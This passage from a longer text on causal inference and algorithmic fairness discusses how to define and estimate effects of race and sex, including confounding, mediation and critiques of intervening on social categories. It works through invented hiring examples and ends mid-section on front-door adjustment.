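Overall, 84.5% of boys and 76.7% of girls finish school, an observed gap of −7.9 points. Averaging over the parents' preference gives 85% for boys and 75% for girls, so the total effect of being a girl is −10 points. The observed gap is smaller than this effect because girls are less common in the families that treat them worst.

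Parental preference is a confounder in this case because it existed before the birth, influenced which children were born and affects their schooling. In the first case, the same preference affected how many children a couple had but not whether any particular child was a boy. An analyst counting from conception would call the problem in the second case selection bias, because the aborted foetuses are missing from the records.

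School files rarely record parents' attitudes. If parents abort female foetuses only when they already have a daughter, the sex of older siblings affects the sex of the next child, and the analyst may need to adjust for it. Older siblings' sex can then also partly substitute for the missing data on attitudes, but it gives no information about the attitudes of parents who have only sons or no other children.

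### Race and the income of the family at conception

Race is harder to place in a graph because it combines several things. *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding* (VanderWeele and Robinson, *Epidemiology*, 2014) lists skin colour, parental skin colour, genetic background and cultural context.

A child's race cannot have influenced how much the parents earned before the child existed. Yet race and family income are strongly associated at conception in the United States, because the same history lies behind both. Slavery and segregation shaped who had children with whom and which ancestry counted as which race. They also shaped which families owned property and where they lived. This opens a back-door path:

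race ← history → family and neighbourhood income at conception → outcome

No file records the history, but averaging over family and neighbourhood income at conception is enough if history affects the outcome only through these variables and race, as with the grandparents' village in the hiring example.

The analyst also has to decide which components "race" includes before deciding what confounds it. If parental skin colour counts as part of a child's race, then any income the parents lost because an employer underpaid them for their colour is already an effect of the child's race. Family income at conception would then be partly a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove that effect.

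A person's race can affect their schooling, hiring and pay, so their adult income lies on the causal path from race to the outcome. Kaufman and the epidemiologist Richard Cooper, quoted by Nuru-Jeter and colleagues, argue that all measured social status comes after race in a racially stratified society. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues accept this for status in adulthood, but allow that socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race. Much of the dispute over whether socioeconomic status is a confounder or a mediator therefore depends on when it was measured.

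The numbers from the first hiring example fit this graph if A stands for race, C=1 for birth into a poor family and M for a university degree, and if history replaces the arrow from C to A. The observed gap is again −24.8 points. Adjusting for family income at conception gives −14, and adjusting for the degree as well gives −10.

### Two interpretations of the adjusted gap

VanderWeele and Robinson offer two ways to interpret such a number. Under the stronger interpretation, the −14 points are the joint effect of the components of race. We imagine the same families, with the same incomes at conception, having children who differ in skin colour and any other components the analyst has listed. This interpretation requires that changing those components is at least conceivable and that the analyst has controlled for everything that confounds their effect. VanderWeele and Robinson discuss difficulties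 with both requirements.

The weaker interpretation leaves race alone and imagines an intervention on income. The adjusted gap is then the disparity that would remain if minority children were born into families with the same distribution of income as the majority's:

remaining gap = sum over c of P(y | A=1, c) × P(c | A=0) − P(y | A=0)

In the example, 20% of minority applicants would come from poor families instead of 80%. Their offer rate would be 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 36.4%, 14 points below the majority's 50.4%. The gap would shrink by 10.8 points.

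The back-door formula weights the two levels of family income by their shares among all applicants, while this formula uses their shares in the majority. Both give −14 here because the disadvantage is the same at both income levels. If employers discriminated more against applicants from poor families, the two results would differ.

The two interpretations also require different assumptions. The stronger one assumes that nothing confounds race and job offers once we know family income. The weaker one assumes that nothing confounds family income and job offers among people of the same race, so an analyst who adopts it has to look for confounders of income. For example, if healthy parents both earn more and raise healthier children, part of the apparent benefit of income is due to the parents' health.

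A degree can be the target of such an intervention as well. The invented example gives a different remaining gap for each one:

| Change for minority applicants | Minority offers | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | −24.8 points |
| Same chance of a degree as majority applicants with the same family income | 29.6% | −20.8 points |
| Same overall share of graduates as the majority (56%), at either family income | 34.4% | −16 points |
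| Same family incomes at conception as the majority | 36.4% | −14 points |
| Same family incomes, and the same chance of a degree at each income | 40.4% | −10 points |

Among people with the same family income, VanderWeele and Robinson's decomposition splits the 14-point disparity into 4 points that equal chances of a degree would eliminate and 10 that would remain. Equalising education would remove 4 points of the gap if minority applicants had the same chances of a degree as majority applicants from equally poor families, but 8.8 points if they had the chances of the majority as a whole.

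Ordinary regression can get this decomposition wrong when race affects several adult characteristics that also influence one another. Suppose race affects health, and poor health both keeps people from finishing a degree and hurts them at interviews. Health is then both a confounder of the degree's effect and a consequence of race. Robins developed the g-formula for this kind of problem, and Benmarhnia and colleagues recommend weighting or g-computation in such cases. *Racial discrimination in medical care settings and opioid pain reliever misuse* treats parental socioeconomic status as a confounder but labels education, income, depressive symptoms and insurance status "confounders/mediators". One of its models uses weights to account for both groups of variables.

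Analysts can apply the weaker interpretation to a selection decision without asking what it would mean to change an applicant's race. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* examines how the US National Institutes of Health choose grant proposals for panel discussion, and considers hypothetical interventions that would equalise Black and white applicants' career stages, types of degree, institutions, scientific areas and preliminary scores. But reviewers assign the preliminary scores, so if they mark Black applicants down, equalising the scores removes some of the discrimination along with any difference in the proposals.

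### Objections to the two interpretations

*Race and Sex Are Causes*, a commentary by Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour, rejects the idea that race can have an effect only if we can conceive of an intervention on it. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, places them among those who hold that race is a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. If they are right, we can call the −14 points an effect of race without the detour through income. The back-door paths are the same either way, so an analyst who accepts their argument still needs to know the family's income at conception.

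Kaufman, who wrote the other commentary, had long criticised the regressions that VanderWeele and Robinson set out to interpret. In a letter about a study of prostate cancer, Kaufman, Millikan and colleagues (2000) object that the effects of race in such studies are poorly defined and that badly measured intermediate variables can produce spurious effects. In *Socioeconomic status and health in blacks and whites*, Kaufman, Cooper and McGee (1997) conclude that researchers are generally not justified in attributing to genetic differences the gap that remains after adjusting for socioeconomic status, because adjustment with imperfect measures leaves some of the confounding in place.

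Adjusting for a mismeasured confounder can leave much of the confounding in place. Suppose the files in the hiring example give the wrong family income for one applicant in five, at random. Adjusting for the recorded income yields a gap of −21.9 points instead of −14, so the adjustment removes only 2.9 of the 10.8 points of confounding. Someone who trusted the files would attribute the remaining 7.9 points to race.

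Errors in measures of socioeconomic status are not random. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues report that Black and white Americans with similar incomes differ greatly in wealth, and that years of schooling is a measure that does not capture differences in quality. They also cite Braveman and colleagues' Californian study of mothers and infants, in which the choice between income and education, or even how either was divided into categories, could determine whether a racial gap was statistically significant. These errors also affect the weaker interpretation, because an analyst who attributes to income the benefits of the wealth that usually comes with it will overestimate how much equalising incomes would achieve.

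In their reply, *Rejoinder*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) restate their aim of showing how such regressions could have a causal meaning without an imagined change of race, and how that meaning depends on whether the analyst controls for early-life or later-life socioeconomic status. Asking what to intervene on, as they do, is a good answer to the complaint about poorly defined effects, since each row of the table above describes a definite change. It does not help with measurement error.

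Tolbert is more sceptical, arguing that race has so many unmeasured confounders that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race causes anything. Benmarhnia and colleagues likewise describe the common causes of race and health as diffuse historical and political processes that no dataset covers. But adjustment can still work if these unmeasured causes all act through measured variables, as history does in the graph above. Family and neighbourhood income probably don't capture every route, because history also affects people through inherited wealth, schools and social contacts. This is a good reason to doubt the size of an estimated total effect, but a weaker reason to withhold judgement on whether race matters at all, since randomised names on CVs provide evidence of an effect on callbacks without any adjustment for family background.

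Tolbert also counts a lack of overlap between groups as a form of confounding, although most authors treat positivity as a separate condition. Where segregation is severe, some combinations of race and social position rarely occur. Benmarhnia and colleagues cite research on preterm birth by Messer and colleagues, in which regressions estimated effects for combinations of segregation and poverty with little or no data. Imagining an intervention on income does not solve this, because predicting how minority children would fare with the majority's family incomes requires records of some minority children who grew up in rich families.

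One response is to look for places where the groups do overlap. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues describe a study in south-west Baltimore that chose two adjoining census tracts, each at least 35% Black and at least 35% white, where both groups had similar incomes and high-school graduation rates. The researchers found that both groups were in equally poor health. But race partly determines where an adult lives, so this comparison leaves out any harm that race does through neighbourhood.

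## Does it mean anything to set a person's race or sex?

Both formulas compute what happens under do(A=a), an intervention that sets the sensitive attribute to a. When the attribute is race or sex, some critics object that nobody can carry out this intervention. Others object that it has no clear definition, so even an all-powerful experimenter would not know what to change. Answering the first objection may not answer the second.

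### Effects that nobody can bring about

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, counts something as a cause only if each person or object under study could have either experienced it or gone without it. A student's schooling can therefore be a cause of her test results. Holland calls race and sex attributes and argues that they can't be causes, because an attribute can change only if the person becomes a different unit of study.

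He compares three explanations of a woman's good exam result: her teacher coached her, she studied, or she is a woman. Coaching is clearly a cause, since the teacher could have left it out. Studying is a borderline case because it is voluntary, and an experimenter could hardly impose it in a verifiable way. He thinks the third explanation means only that women did better than men in the exam. He considers an arrow from an attribute to an outcome "meaningless".

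Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, traces the motto "no causation without manipulation" to Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin. He adds that Holland accepted interventions that, for physical or ethical reasons, nobody will ever carry out. Holland's objection therefore goes beyond the practical obstacles to a randomised trial. He denies that the same person could have had a different race or sex at all. If A in the hiring example stood for race, he would not let an analyst delete its factor from the joint distribution. The −14 points would be an association, a gap between groups with the same mix of regions.

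Judea Pearl defines a cause differently. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he treats a variable as a cause if other variables respond to it. Sex is a cause in this sense because hormone levels and height depend on it. The expression do(x) describes a change in X alone, after which the variables that respond to X still do so in the same way. The definition does not depend on how anyone might bring about the change.

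Pearl developed this reply in a dispute about obesity. Hernán and Taubman had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined, because diet and exercise can lead to the same body weight but different death rates. Pearl answered that diet and exercise have side effects, which do(obesity) excludes. He compared obesity to air pressure. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, yet it makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride.

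*On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) explains that the effect of an impossible intervention can still be useful to know. Suppose a diet changes a person's cholesterol by a units, and each unit of cholesterol changes life expectancy by b years. If the diet has no other effect on life expectancy, its total effect is a × b. Researchers who find that b is close to zero can therefore reject every diet that works only through cholesterol, including diets that nobody has tried.

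Researchers can also test such a number indirectly if the graph allows several valid adjustment sets, because all of them should give the same answer. For the second invented employer, averaging over the parent's work in the industry gives an effect of zero, as does averaging over the grandparents' religion and the district together. A clear difference between the two results would have shown that the graph was wrong. The first employer's graph has only one valid set, so researchers cannot use this test there.

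The comparison with cholesterol is less helpful for race. Doctors try to lower cholesterol, but public programmes to improve people's prospects don't work by changing their race, so the effect of race does not set a limit on what those programmes could achieve. The effect is still useful because it measures how strongly schools, employers and others respond to race, which they can change.

Suppose the unit of study in Holland's exam example is a couple's next conception instead of a grown woman. The same couple could have a daughter or a son, which meets Holland's requirement, and sex at conception is almost random. Both Holland and Pearl can then accept the difference between the daughters' and the sons' average exam results as an effect of sex.

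So Holland's requirement does not rule out all effects of sex, but it rightly makes the analyst specify the unit and when the change takes place. Pearl's notation does not specify these unless the graph does. Setting sex at conception changes a person's upbringing and schooling, whereas setting it on the day of an exam changes at most how the examiner marks the paper. Race, unlike sex, is not assigned by chance at conception.

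Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees that personal identity is not the real problem and argues that what matters is whether race can vary independently of a person's other characteristics. He also warns that an intervention can make sense and still be the wrong one for the question being asked. For example, someone who asks whether an employer discriminated against a candidate last week does not want to know what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, because she would then probably never have applied for that job.

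### The argument from social construction

Pearl's reply assumes that we can tell one variable from another, as we can with pressure and temperature, even though changing one often changes the other. Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubts that race is distinct from its supposed effects in this way. She writes in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the debate about manipulating race "has proceeded on the wrong terms", because the causal model of discrimination is wrong for reasons other than the practical limits of manipulation.

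Mossé and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes others to treat her worse.
2. A causal model can treat race as a cause only if race has modular effects.
3. Because society constructs race, the effects of race are not modular.
4. Therefore, causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

They illustrate the failure of modularity with colours. Nobody can change an object from red to blue and keep it crimson, because crimson is a shade of red. A model with separate variables for colour and shade, and an arrow between them, would therefore describe interventions that make no sense. They claim that race has a similar relation to names, schooling and neighbourhoods.

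Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue for this claim in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* by distinguishing causing something from constituting it, which means being part of what makes it the thing it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break. The rock and the window exist independently, and the throw comes before the break. By contrast, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule rather than cause it, and August partly constitutes summer in the northern hemisphere.

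Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is Catholicism. A graph might contain the variable "Catholic" and others for attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting the pope's authority. They argue that an arrow in either direction between "Catholic" and the other variables would be a mistake, because it is unclear what being Catholic means apart from these beliefs and practices, or what they mean apart from Catholicism.

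Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that some Catholics skip Mass, and that an experimenter could tell an employer about such a person, but their argument is about the category. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass, a modular model would imply that "Catholic" kept its present meaning and all its other effects. This is absurd, they argue, because the change would alter what a Catholic is.

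They apply the same reasoning to sex in the Berkeley admissions case. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status. The usual graph, which has an arrow from sex to choice of department, instead treats sex as a bodily trait that happens to affect who applies to study mathematics. If women applied to mathematics as often as men did, being a woman would no longer mean quite the same thing, and admissions officers might respond to it differently.

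To show why the social meaning matters, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This may be irrational or unkind, but it is not wrong in the way that sex discrimination is. It would be wrong in that way if society treated people with attached earlobes as unsuited to mathematics and steered them away from it. The rejection would then be discriminatory because of a social pattern that the causal graph treats as a separate effect of the trait.

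If they are right, the truncated factorisation formula fails for a model that separates sex or religion from its constituents. In the hiring example, the formula deletes P(a | c) and keeps P(m | a, c) and P(y | a, m, c), which assumes that degrees and job offers would still depend on religion as they do now. But if low graduation rates partly constitute the minority's social position, these factors do not describe separate mechanisms, and the result is not a well-defined causal effect.

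This objection is strongest when the intervention applies to everyone. Under do(A=1), all 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and no majority is left among them, yet the formula still subtracts 10 points from everyone's chances for belonging to the minority. The problem largely disappears if we read the −14 points as the average effect of changing one applicant at a time, because a single change does not alter what the category means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that individual cases interest researchers only as evidence about how categories work in general. But finding out how one employer treats its applicants does not require predicting what would happen in a society where the category has changed.

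The earlobe example also supports a narrower conclusion than they draw from it. It explains why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. But the officer's dislike of attached earlobes still causes rejections, and an experiment could measure how many. So the example shows that a causal effect is not enough to establish discrimination, without showing that sex has no definite effect.

In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that empirical tests are possible, but say that each one relies on a sociological theory of what race is and a normative theory of fair treatment. They object that researchers rarely state or defend either theory.

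### Replacing race with perceived race

One way to answer the argument is to change its first premise, so that discrimination no longer requires race itself to be the cause. In 2011, Greiner and Rubin proposed studying the effect of perceived race instead. An employer's perception can change even if the applicant's race can't, and it begins at a definite time, when the employer first perceives the applicant's race.

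To apply this to the hiring example, let S be the religion that the employer perceives. Assume that the employer perceives it correctly and that actual religion affects the decision only through this perception. The analyst deletes the factor for S and keeps all the others, including the one for actual religion:

P(y | do(S=s)) = sum over c, a and m of P(c) × P(a | c) × P(m | a, c) × P(y | s, m, c)

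The result is a difference of −10 points, the same as when an auditor swaps the religion on every CV. This is an effect of perceived religion and leaves out the 4 points that come through schooling.

Weinberger objects that, although perceived race can replace race on the direct path to the decision, the current employer's perception does not explain why an applicant has or lacks a qualification. He also points out that we can interpret a difference in callback rates without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee or when each of them noticed the applicant's race.

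Mossé and colleagues object that the proposal runs into the same problem again. If names and education are part of what race is, then perceiving someone's race also involves perceiving their name and education in a certain way. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats perceived race as something that can be changed on its own. The 10 points still mean something, but they may include the effect of changes in how the employer views the rest of the CV.

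### Splitting race into components

Sen and Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", with components such as skin colour, names, dialect and neighbourhood. Researchers can manipulate some of these components, though not the whole bundle. On this view, racial discrimination occurs if any component causes worse treatment, and only the component under study has to be modular.

Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, formalise this idea for exam questions. One of their examples is a mathematics question about basketball from a 1980s American college admissions test. About 27% more male than female test-takers answered it correctly. They consider it unclear what would have happened to a girl if she had been a boy. They ask instead what would have happened if her exposure to sport had been typical of boys.

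They build on a method that Robins and Richardson proposed in 2010. Its standard example is the cigarette, which contains nicotine and other substances. Smokers get both together, but someone could make a cigarette without nicotine, so it makes sense to ask about the effect of each separately. The method therefore gives each component its own variable.

Religion in the hiring example can have two components as well. Let A_Y be what the employer responds to and A_D what schools and universities respond to. In the records, the two always have the same value, but in principle someone could change what the employer sees and leave everything else alone. With two components, the truncated formula becomes

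P(y | do(A_Y=a, A_D=b)) = sum over c and m of P(c) × P(m | b, c) × P(y | a, m, c)

| Component the employer responds to (A_Y) | Component that affects schooling (A_D) | Offers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Majority | 45% |
| Minority | Majority | 35% |
| Majority | Minority | 41% |
| Minority | Minority | 31% |

Changing only what the employer responds to lowers offers by 10 points, and changing only what affects schooling lowers them by 4. These are the direct and indirect effects from before, but they are now simpler to interpret. The original definition refers to the degree each person would have had under a different religion, which nobody can observe together with their actual degree. Here, an experimenter could in principle set both components to definite values.

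The calculation still assumes that the component that affects schooling influences offers only through the degree. The records can't confirm this, because they contain no one whose components differ. If schools also taught minority children different interview manners, some of the schooling component's effect would be counted in the employer's 10 points.

Kohler-Hausmann's more basic objection, which Mossé and colleagues discuss, is that manipulating one component might change how all the components relate to one another. For example, an experiment that flooded a city with CVs from applicants called Jamal could change how common employers think the name is among Black people, and so what they infer from it. A few hundred CVs probably wouldn't do this, but a large policy might. The numbers in the table are therefore best read as effects of components under present conditions. Their sum should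 be called the "effect of religion" only if the list of components is complete.

### Keeping race separate from its signals

Weinberger denies that social construction implies a failure of modularity. He argues that even if society creates racial categories, a person's race need not be the same as the names and other signals by which people recognise it. If they are distinct, researchers can change a signal without changing the person's race.

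An experiment that randomises the names on CVs differs from an ordinary intervention because it depends on employers not knowing about the randomisation. Randomising the names cuts the link between the name and the applicant's race, but the name influences employers only because they believe that the link exists.

The calculation is the same as for perceived religion, except that S now stands for the religion that the CV signals. Actual religion keeps its factor, P(a | c), and only the signal's factor is dropped. The result is again −10 points. Weinberger would interpret this as an effect of religion along one path, because the employer responds to the signal as evidence of the applicant's religion. This model also allows religion to affect degrees, which was not possible when perceived religion replaced it.

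Mossé and colleagues doubt that this reply works for every trait. To avoid the modularity problem entirely, one would have to classify universities, social class and even subordination as signals of race rather than parts of it. Race itself would then consist only of ancestry and appearance, which is the "thin" view of social construction that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. Mossé and colleagues also cite evidence from Hu that a racially distinctive name changes how people interpret an applicant's university, home town and work experience.

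That evidence matters more for explaining the measured effect than for determining its size. If a minority name makes the employer value the same degree less, the name still causes the whole drop in offers. But the researcher can't claim that the employer's view of everything else stayed the same.

Weinberger limits his claims to cases in which a person or institution detects someone's race and responds to it. He says that redlining, which uses neighbourhoods as indirect proxies, is harder to analyse, and that whether it makes sense to model race as a cause can depend on the situation. His account is convincing for an employer reading a CV. It is less helpful for the 4 points that come through schooling, because they may result from many people's treatment of the minority over many years.

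### Race as a summary of lower-level features

Mossé and colleagues accept that race is socially constructed and that researchers can't vary it independently of its constituents. But they reject the assumption that race and its constituents must appear in the same causal model, and instead use two: one with the detailed features and one in which race summarises them. They require modularity within each model, but not in the relationship between them.

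They explain the idea with a bird that pecks at anything red. In the detailed model, the cause of pecking is the exact shade, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise. In the simpler model, the cause is the colour, red or blue. A rule called an alignment translates crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if changing the shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the shade and then changing the colour. Mossé and colleagues call this condition causal consistency. It holds here because every change from a red shade to a blue one stops the bird from pecking.

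For race, the detailed model contains features such as appearance, ancestry, name, education and work history. An alignment specifies which combinations of these features count as which race. Changing a person's race then means changing these features so that the person falls into a different category. If causal consistency holds, a CV experiment that changes only the name measures the effect of race, because any other change of features that led to the same race would have the same effect on the employer.

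This condition is demanding, and it fails badly in the hiring example. Suppose that being in the religious minority consists partly of a person's schooling, so that changing their religion can also change whether they have a degree. If both regions are equally common, majority applicants have a 65% chance of an offer with a degree and 25% without one. For minority applicants, the chances are 55% and 15%. Changing a majority graduate into a minority graduate lowers the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, but changing them into a minority applicant without a degree lowers it by 50. Changing a majority applicant without a degree into a minority graduate raises it by 30.

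Mossé and colleagues anticipate this difficulty. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" and changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, may both suggest a different race, but employers may respond differently to the two changes. One can relax the condition and average the separate effects, but someone has to choose the weights. Mossé and colleagues consider it an open and largely empirical question whether any plausible definition of race is consistent enough across situations.

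Under one natural choice of weights, applicants who change religion have a degree as often as people of their new religion from the same region. The simpler model contains only region, religion and offer. The degree is part of A and no longer has its own factor, so the truncated formula reduces to back-door adjustment for region, and the total effect is again −14 points. With these weights, the total effect is the same whether the degree is a consequence of religion or part of it, because the formula averages over the degree in either case. But if the degree is part of religion, the total effect can no longer be divided into direct and indirect effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument therefore does much more damage to that division than to the total effect.

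The choice of features can also decide a court case. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether dismissing a man for being gay was sex discrimination. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men and concluded that she would have kept her job. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women and concluded that she would also have been dismissed. Both sides changed the employee's sex but disagreed about what to hold fixed.

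Mossé and colleagues also use their framework to interpret the idea that discrimination claims are about what constitutes a category. One can ask how an employer would have treated the same person if society had constructed race differently, rather than how it would have treated a person of another race. In the hiring example, this means changing the factors that the truncated formula keeps, for instance so that degrees or job offers no longer depend on religion. One can't answer this causal question with the formula alone, because the records describe only the present mechanisms.

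### Letting other traits vary with race

According to Leavitt, many participants in the debate assume that an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. Sen and Wasow therefore study one cue at a time, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that such comparisons miss the category as it exists in society. Leavitt rejects this assumption, arguing that actual or presumed descent determines who counts as Black or white, so researchers can combine either category with any neighbourhood, accent or criminal record.

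His effects compare how the same decision-maker would respond to two different people. Let q_a(c, m) be the weight that the researcher gives to region c and degree m among applicants of religion a. In the notation of the hiring example, his general formula is

effect = sum over c and m of [P(y | A=1, m, c) × q_1(c, m) − P(y | A=0, m, c) × q_0(c, m)]

The three ways of composing CVs for the invented employer correspond to three choices of weights. Weighting both religions equally gives the all-else-equal effect of −10 points, and weighting them by each group's actual mix gives what Leavitt calls the within-race effect, −24.8 points. The truncated factorisation formula uses the weights P(c) × P(m | a, c), which give a mixed effect of −14 points.

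One experiment can recover all of these only if it assigns profiles to decision-makers at random and includes every profile with a positive weight. The profiles do not have to be equally common in both racial groups. Leavitt therefore uses "confounding" only for problems with the assignment, such as when prosecutors who bring charges more often also receive more files about Black suspects. A correlation between race and neighbourhood is not confounding in his sense, and the researcher has to decide whether to include it in the effect.

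He applies this to a 2024 experiment by Zárate and colleagues with a national sample of Hispanic adults in the United States. Each participant read about a fictional politician, either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. They then heard a campaign speech either entirely in English, with two sentences in American-accented Spanish, or with the same two sentences in native-accented Spanish. One actor recorded all three versions, and the experiment used the same recordings for both candidates. Participants rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined trust, liking, feeling represented and willingness to vote for him.

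For the weights, Leavitt used Spanish-language advertisements by candidates for the House of Representatives between 2010 and 2018. Of the candidates who campaigned in Spanish, 49 were Anglo, meaning non-Hispanic white, and 77 were Hispanic. The table shows how often each group spoke with a native accent and how participants rated the two fictional candidates:

| Candidate | Average rating, American accent | Average rating, native accent | Share with a native accent in real advertisements |
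|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 | 4% |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 83% |

The effect of being Hispanic is −0.01 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.03) if both candidates have a native accent 52% of the time, which is the average for all these campaigners. If each candidate instead has a native accent as often as real candidates of his group do, the Hispanic candidate's average is about 0.60 and the Anglo candidate's is about 0.50, so the effect is 0.10 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15).

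The whole difference in the ratings comes from the accent, since participants liked the native accent just as much when the Anglo candidate had it. Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do prefer a Hispanic candidate, provided that he speaks as Hispanic candidates typically do. Whether this is a preference for Hispanic candidates or for people who speak Spanish well depends on whether we count the accent as part of being Hispanic.

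The result also applies only to speeches that contained some Spanish. For the speech entirely in English, Leavitt found that participants preferred a candidate they perceived as Hispanic by 0.14, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.20. This estimate covers the participants whose perception the name and description would change. Accent also affected perception, as 35% of participants perceived the Anglo candidate as Hispanic when he spoke with a native accent, compared with 8% when he spoke only English.

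The within-race effect can be large even if the decision-maker ignores race completely, which is a drawback for anyone trying to detect discrimination. If the invented employer stopped taking religion into account but treated degrees and regions as before, the within-group effect of religion would still be −14.8 points. That would be a real effect of showing the employer typical members of each group. But if A includes region and schooling, we can't tell from the number whether the employer penalises religion or birth in a poorer region.

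Leavitt acknowledges that statistics can't determine which effect to study. Researchers studying police violence, for instance, might hold fixed whether a civilian openly carries a weapon, because that can justify force, and let clothing and neighbourhood vary with race, because neither can justify force. He agrees with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that such choices are often moral, but argues that estimating the chosen effect is not a moral question.

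## When a common cause is not in the data

The first employer's files contain region of birth, so averaging over it gives the correct −14 points. Real files often lack such a column, because few employers ask where an applicant's parents lived or what they owned. In some graphs the effect can still be computed without the missing column, but in others the remaining records don't determine it, and the analyst can at best give a range.

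### Three models that produce the same records

If the employer deletes the region column, the 1,000 applicants look like this:

| Religion (A) | Degree (M) | Applicants | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (0) | No (0) | 220 | 60 |
| Majority (0) | Yes (1) | 280 | 192 |
| Minority (1) | No (0) | 330 | 38 |
| Minority (1) | Yes (1) | 170 | 90 |

The true model, with region as a hidden common cause, produces these numbers exactly. For example, majority graduates with an offer make up 0.192 of all applicants, which is the sum of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 from the richer region and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 from the poorer one. In this model the total effect of religion is −14 points.

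A second model has no confounder. Minority membership is random, and universities and the employer respond to religion at the rates in the table. This model produces the same table, but the total effect of religion is now the whole observed gap, −24.8 points.

In a third model, religion has no effect. Half of the applicants' families came from a settlement where everyone belongs to the minority, and half from one where everyone belongs to the majority. Universities and the employer respond to the settlement exactly as they respond to religion in the second model. The table is again the same, but changing someone's religion would change nothing.

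All three models are consistent with a graph in which a hidden variable may affect religion, degree and offer, since an arrow allows an effect of zero. They share this graph and the same observed distribution but have different causal effects, so the effect is not identified. With a million applicants, every number in the table would be a thousand times larger, and all three models would still fit the data.

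Experimental data could distinguish the three models. If an auditor swapped the religion on every CV, offers would fall by 10 points in the first, by 15.7 in the second and not at all in the third.

### Hidden causes that do no harm

A Markovian model leaves out no common cause, so every effect can be identified. An analyst who wants only the effect of religion can often use a weaker assumption. The standard fairness model of Plečko and Bareinboim is a template for such cases. It sorts all variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome. Arrows run from the attribute and the confounders to the mediators and the outcome, and from the mediators to the outcome. The attribute and the confounders may share hidden causes. The analyst does not need to know how the variables within a group affect one another.

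In the hiring example, the hidden cause could be the village where the grandparents lived, which affected both a family's religion and its region. The model is then not Markovian, but averaging over region still gives the total effect, because region lies on every back-door path and is not a collider on any of them.

Plečko and Bareinboim then add further hidden causes one at a time. In terms of the hiring example, the results are:

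| Additional hidden cause shared by | Total effect | Direct and indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| Degree and offer | Identified | Not identified |
| Region and offer | Not identified | Not identified |
| Region and degree | Not identified | Not identified |
| Religion and degree | Not identified | Not identified |
| Religion and offer | Not identified | Not identified |

A hidden cause of region and offers is a problem because region becomes a collider between that cause and the village. An auditor can then get a wrong answer whether or not they adjust for region, as with the second employer's harbour district when it affected religion.

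The damage occurs only when both hidden causes are present. In the first employer's original graph, region causes religion and no hidden cause links them. Something that affected both region and offers, such as the grandparents' wealth, could then affect religion only through region, so averaging over region would still give −14 points.

An effect that the template leaves unidentified can sometimes be identified by treating the confounders as separate variables. Suppose the confounders are region and the parents' schooling, one hidden cause links religion to region, and a different one links the parents' schooling to offers. If the confounders are treated as a single group, this looks like the second row of the table. But no single variable is linked to both hidden causes, and adjusting for region and schooling together blocks every back-door path. Plečko and Bareinboim find no such remedy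 for a hidden cause shared by the attribute and the outcome themselves.

### Berkeley with a hidden common cause

The first row of the table matters for the Berkeley admissions, with department in place of the degree. Kruskal objected to Bickel's analysis on the grounds that such a hidden cause might exist. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that, to their knowledge, later papers on the case did not address this objection, and they offer a test that allows for such a cause.

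The test assumes that nothing confounds sex itself. Suppose also that sex has no direct effect on decisions. Each applicant then has a fixed answer that department d would give them, whatever their sex. The share of women who apply to d and get in cannot exceed the share of all applicants whom d would admit. Likewise, the share of men who apply to d and are turned down cannot exceed the share whom d would reject. These two shares add up to 1. The same holds with the sexes exchanged, so for every department

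(larger of the two sexes' P(admitted, d | sex)) + (larger of the two sexes' P(rejected, d | sex)) ≤ 1

If any department's records violate this inequality, sex has a direct effect, whatever the hidden causes are. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that no stronger test is possible with such data, because if all the inequalities hold, some model without a direct effect reproduces the records.

The test has almost no power on the Berkeley data. Even among applicants to the six largest departments, no department received more than a third of the applications from either sex. The left-hand side therefore cannot exceed two thirds, even if a department admitted every man and rejected every woman. Once we allow for Kruskal's hidden cause, we cannot use the admissions figures to establish or rule out sex discrimination within departments.

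### Front-door adjustment

A mediator can sometimes make up for a missing confounder. Suppose region is again hidden for a third employer. Unlike in the first employer's case, region does not affect who gets a degree and the employer ignores religion.

P(M=1 | A) = 0.6 − 0.1A

P(Y=1 | M, C) = 0.3 + 0.4M − 0.1C

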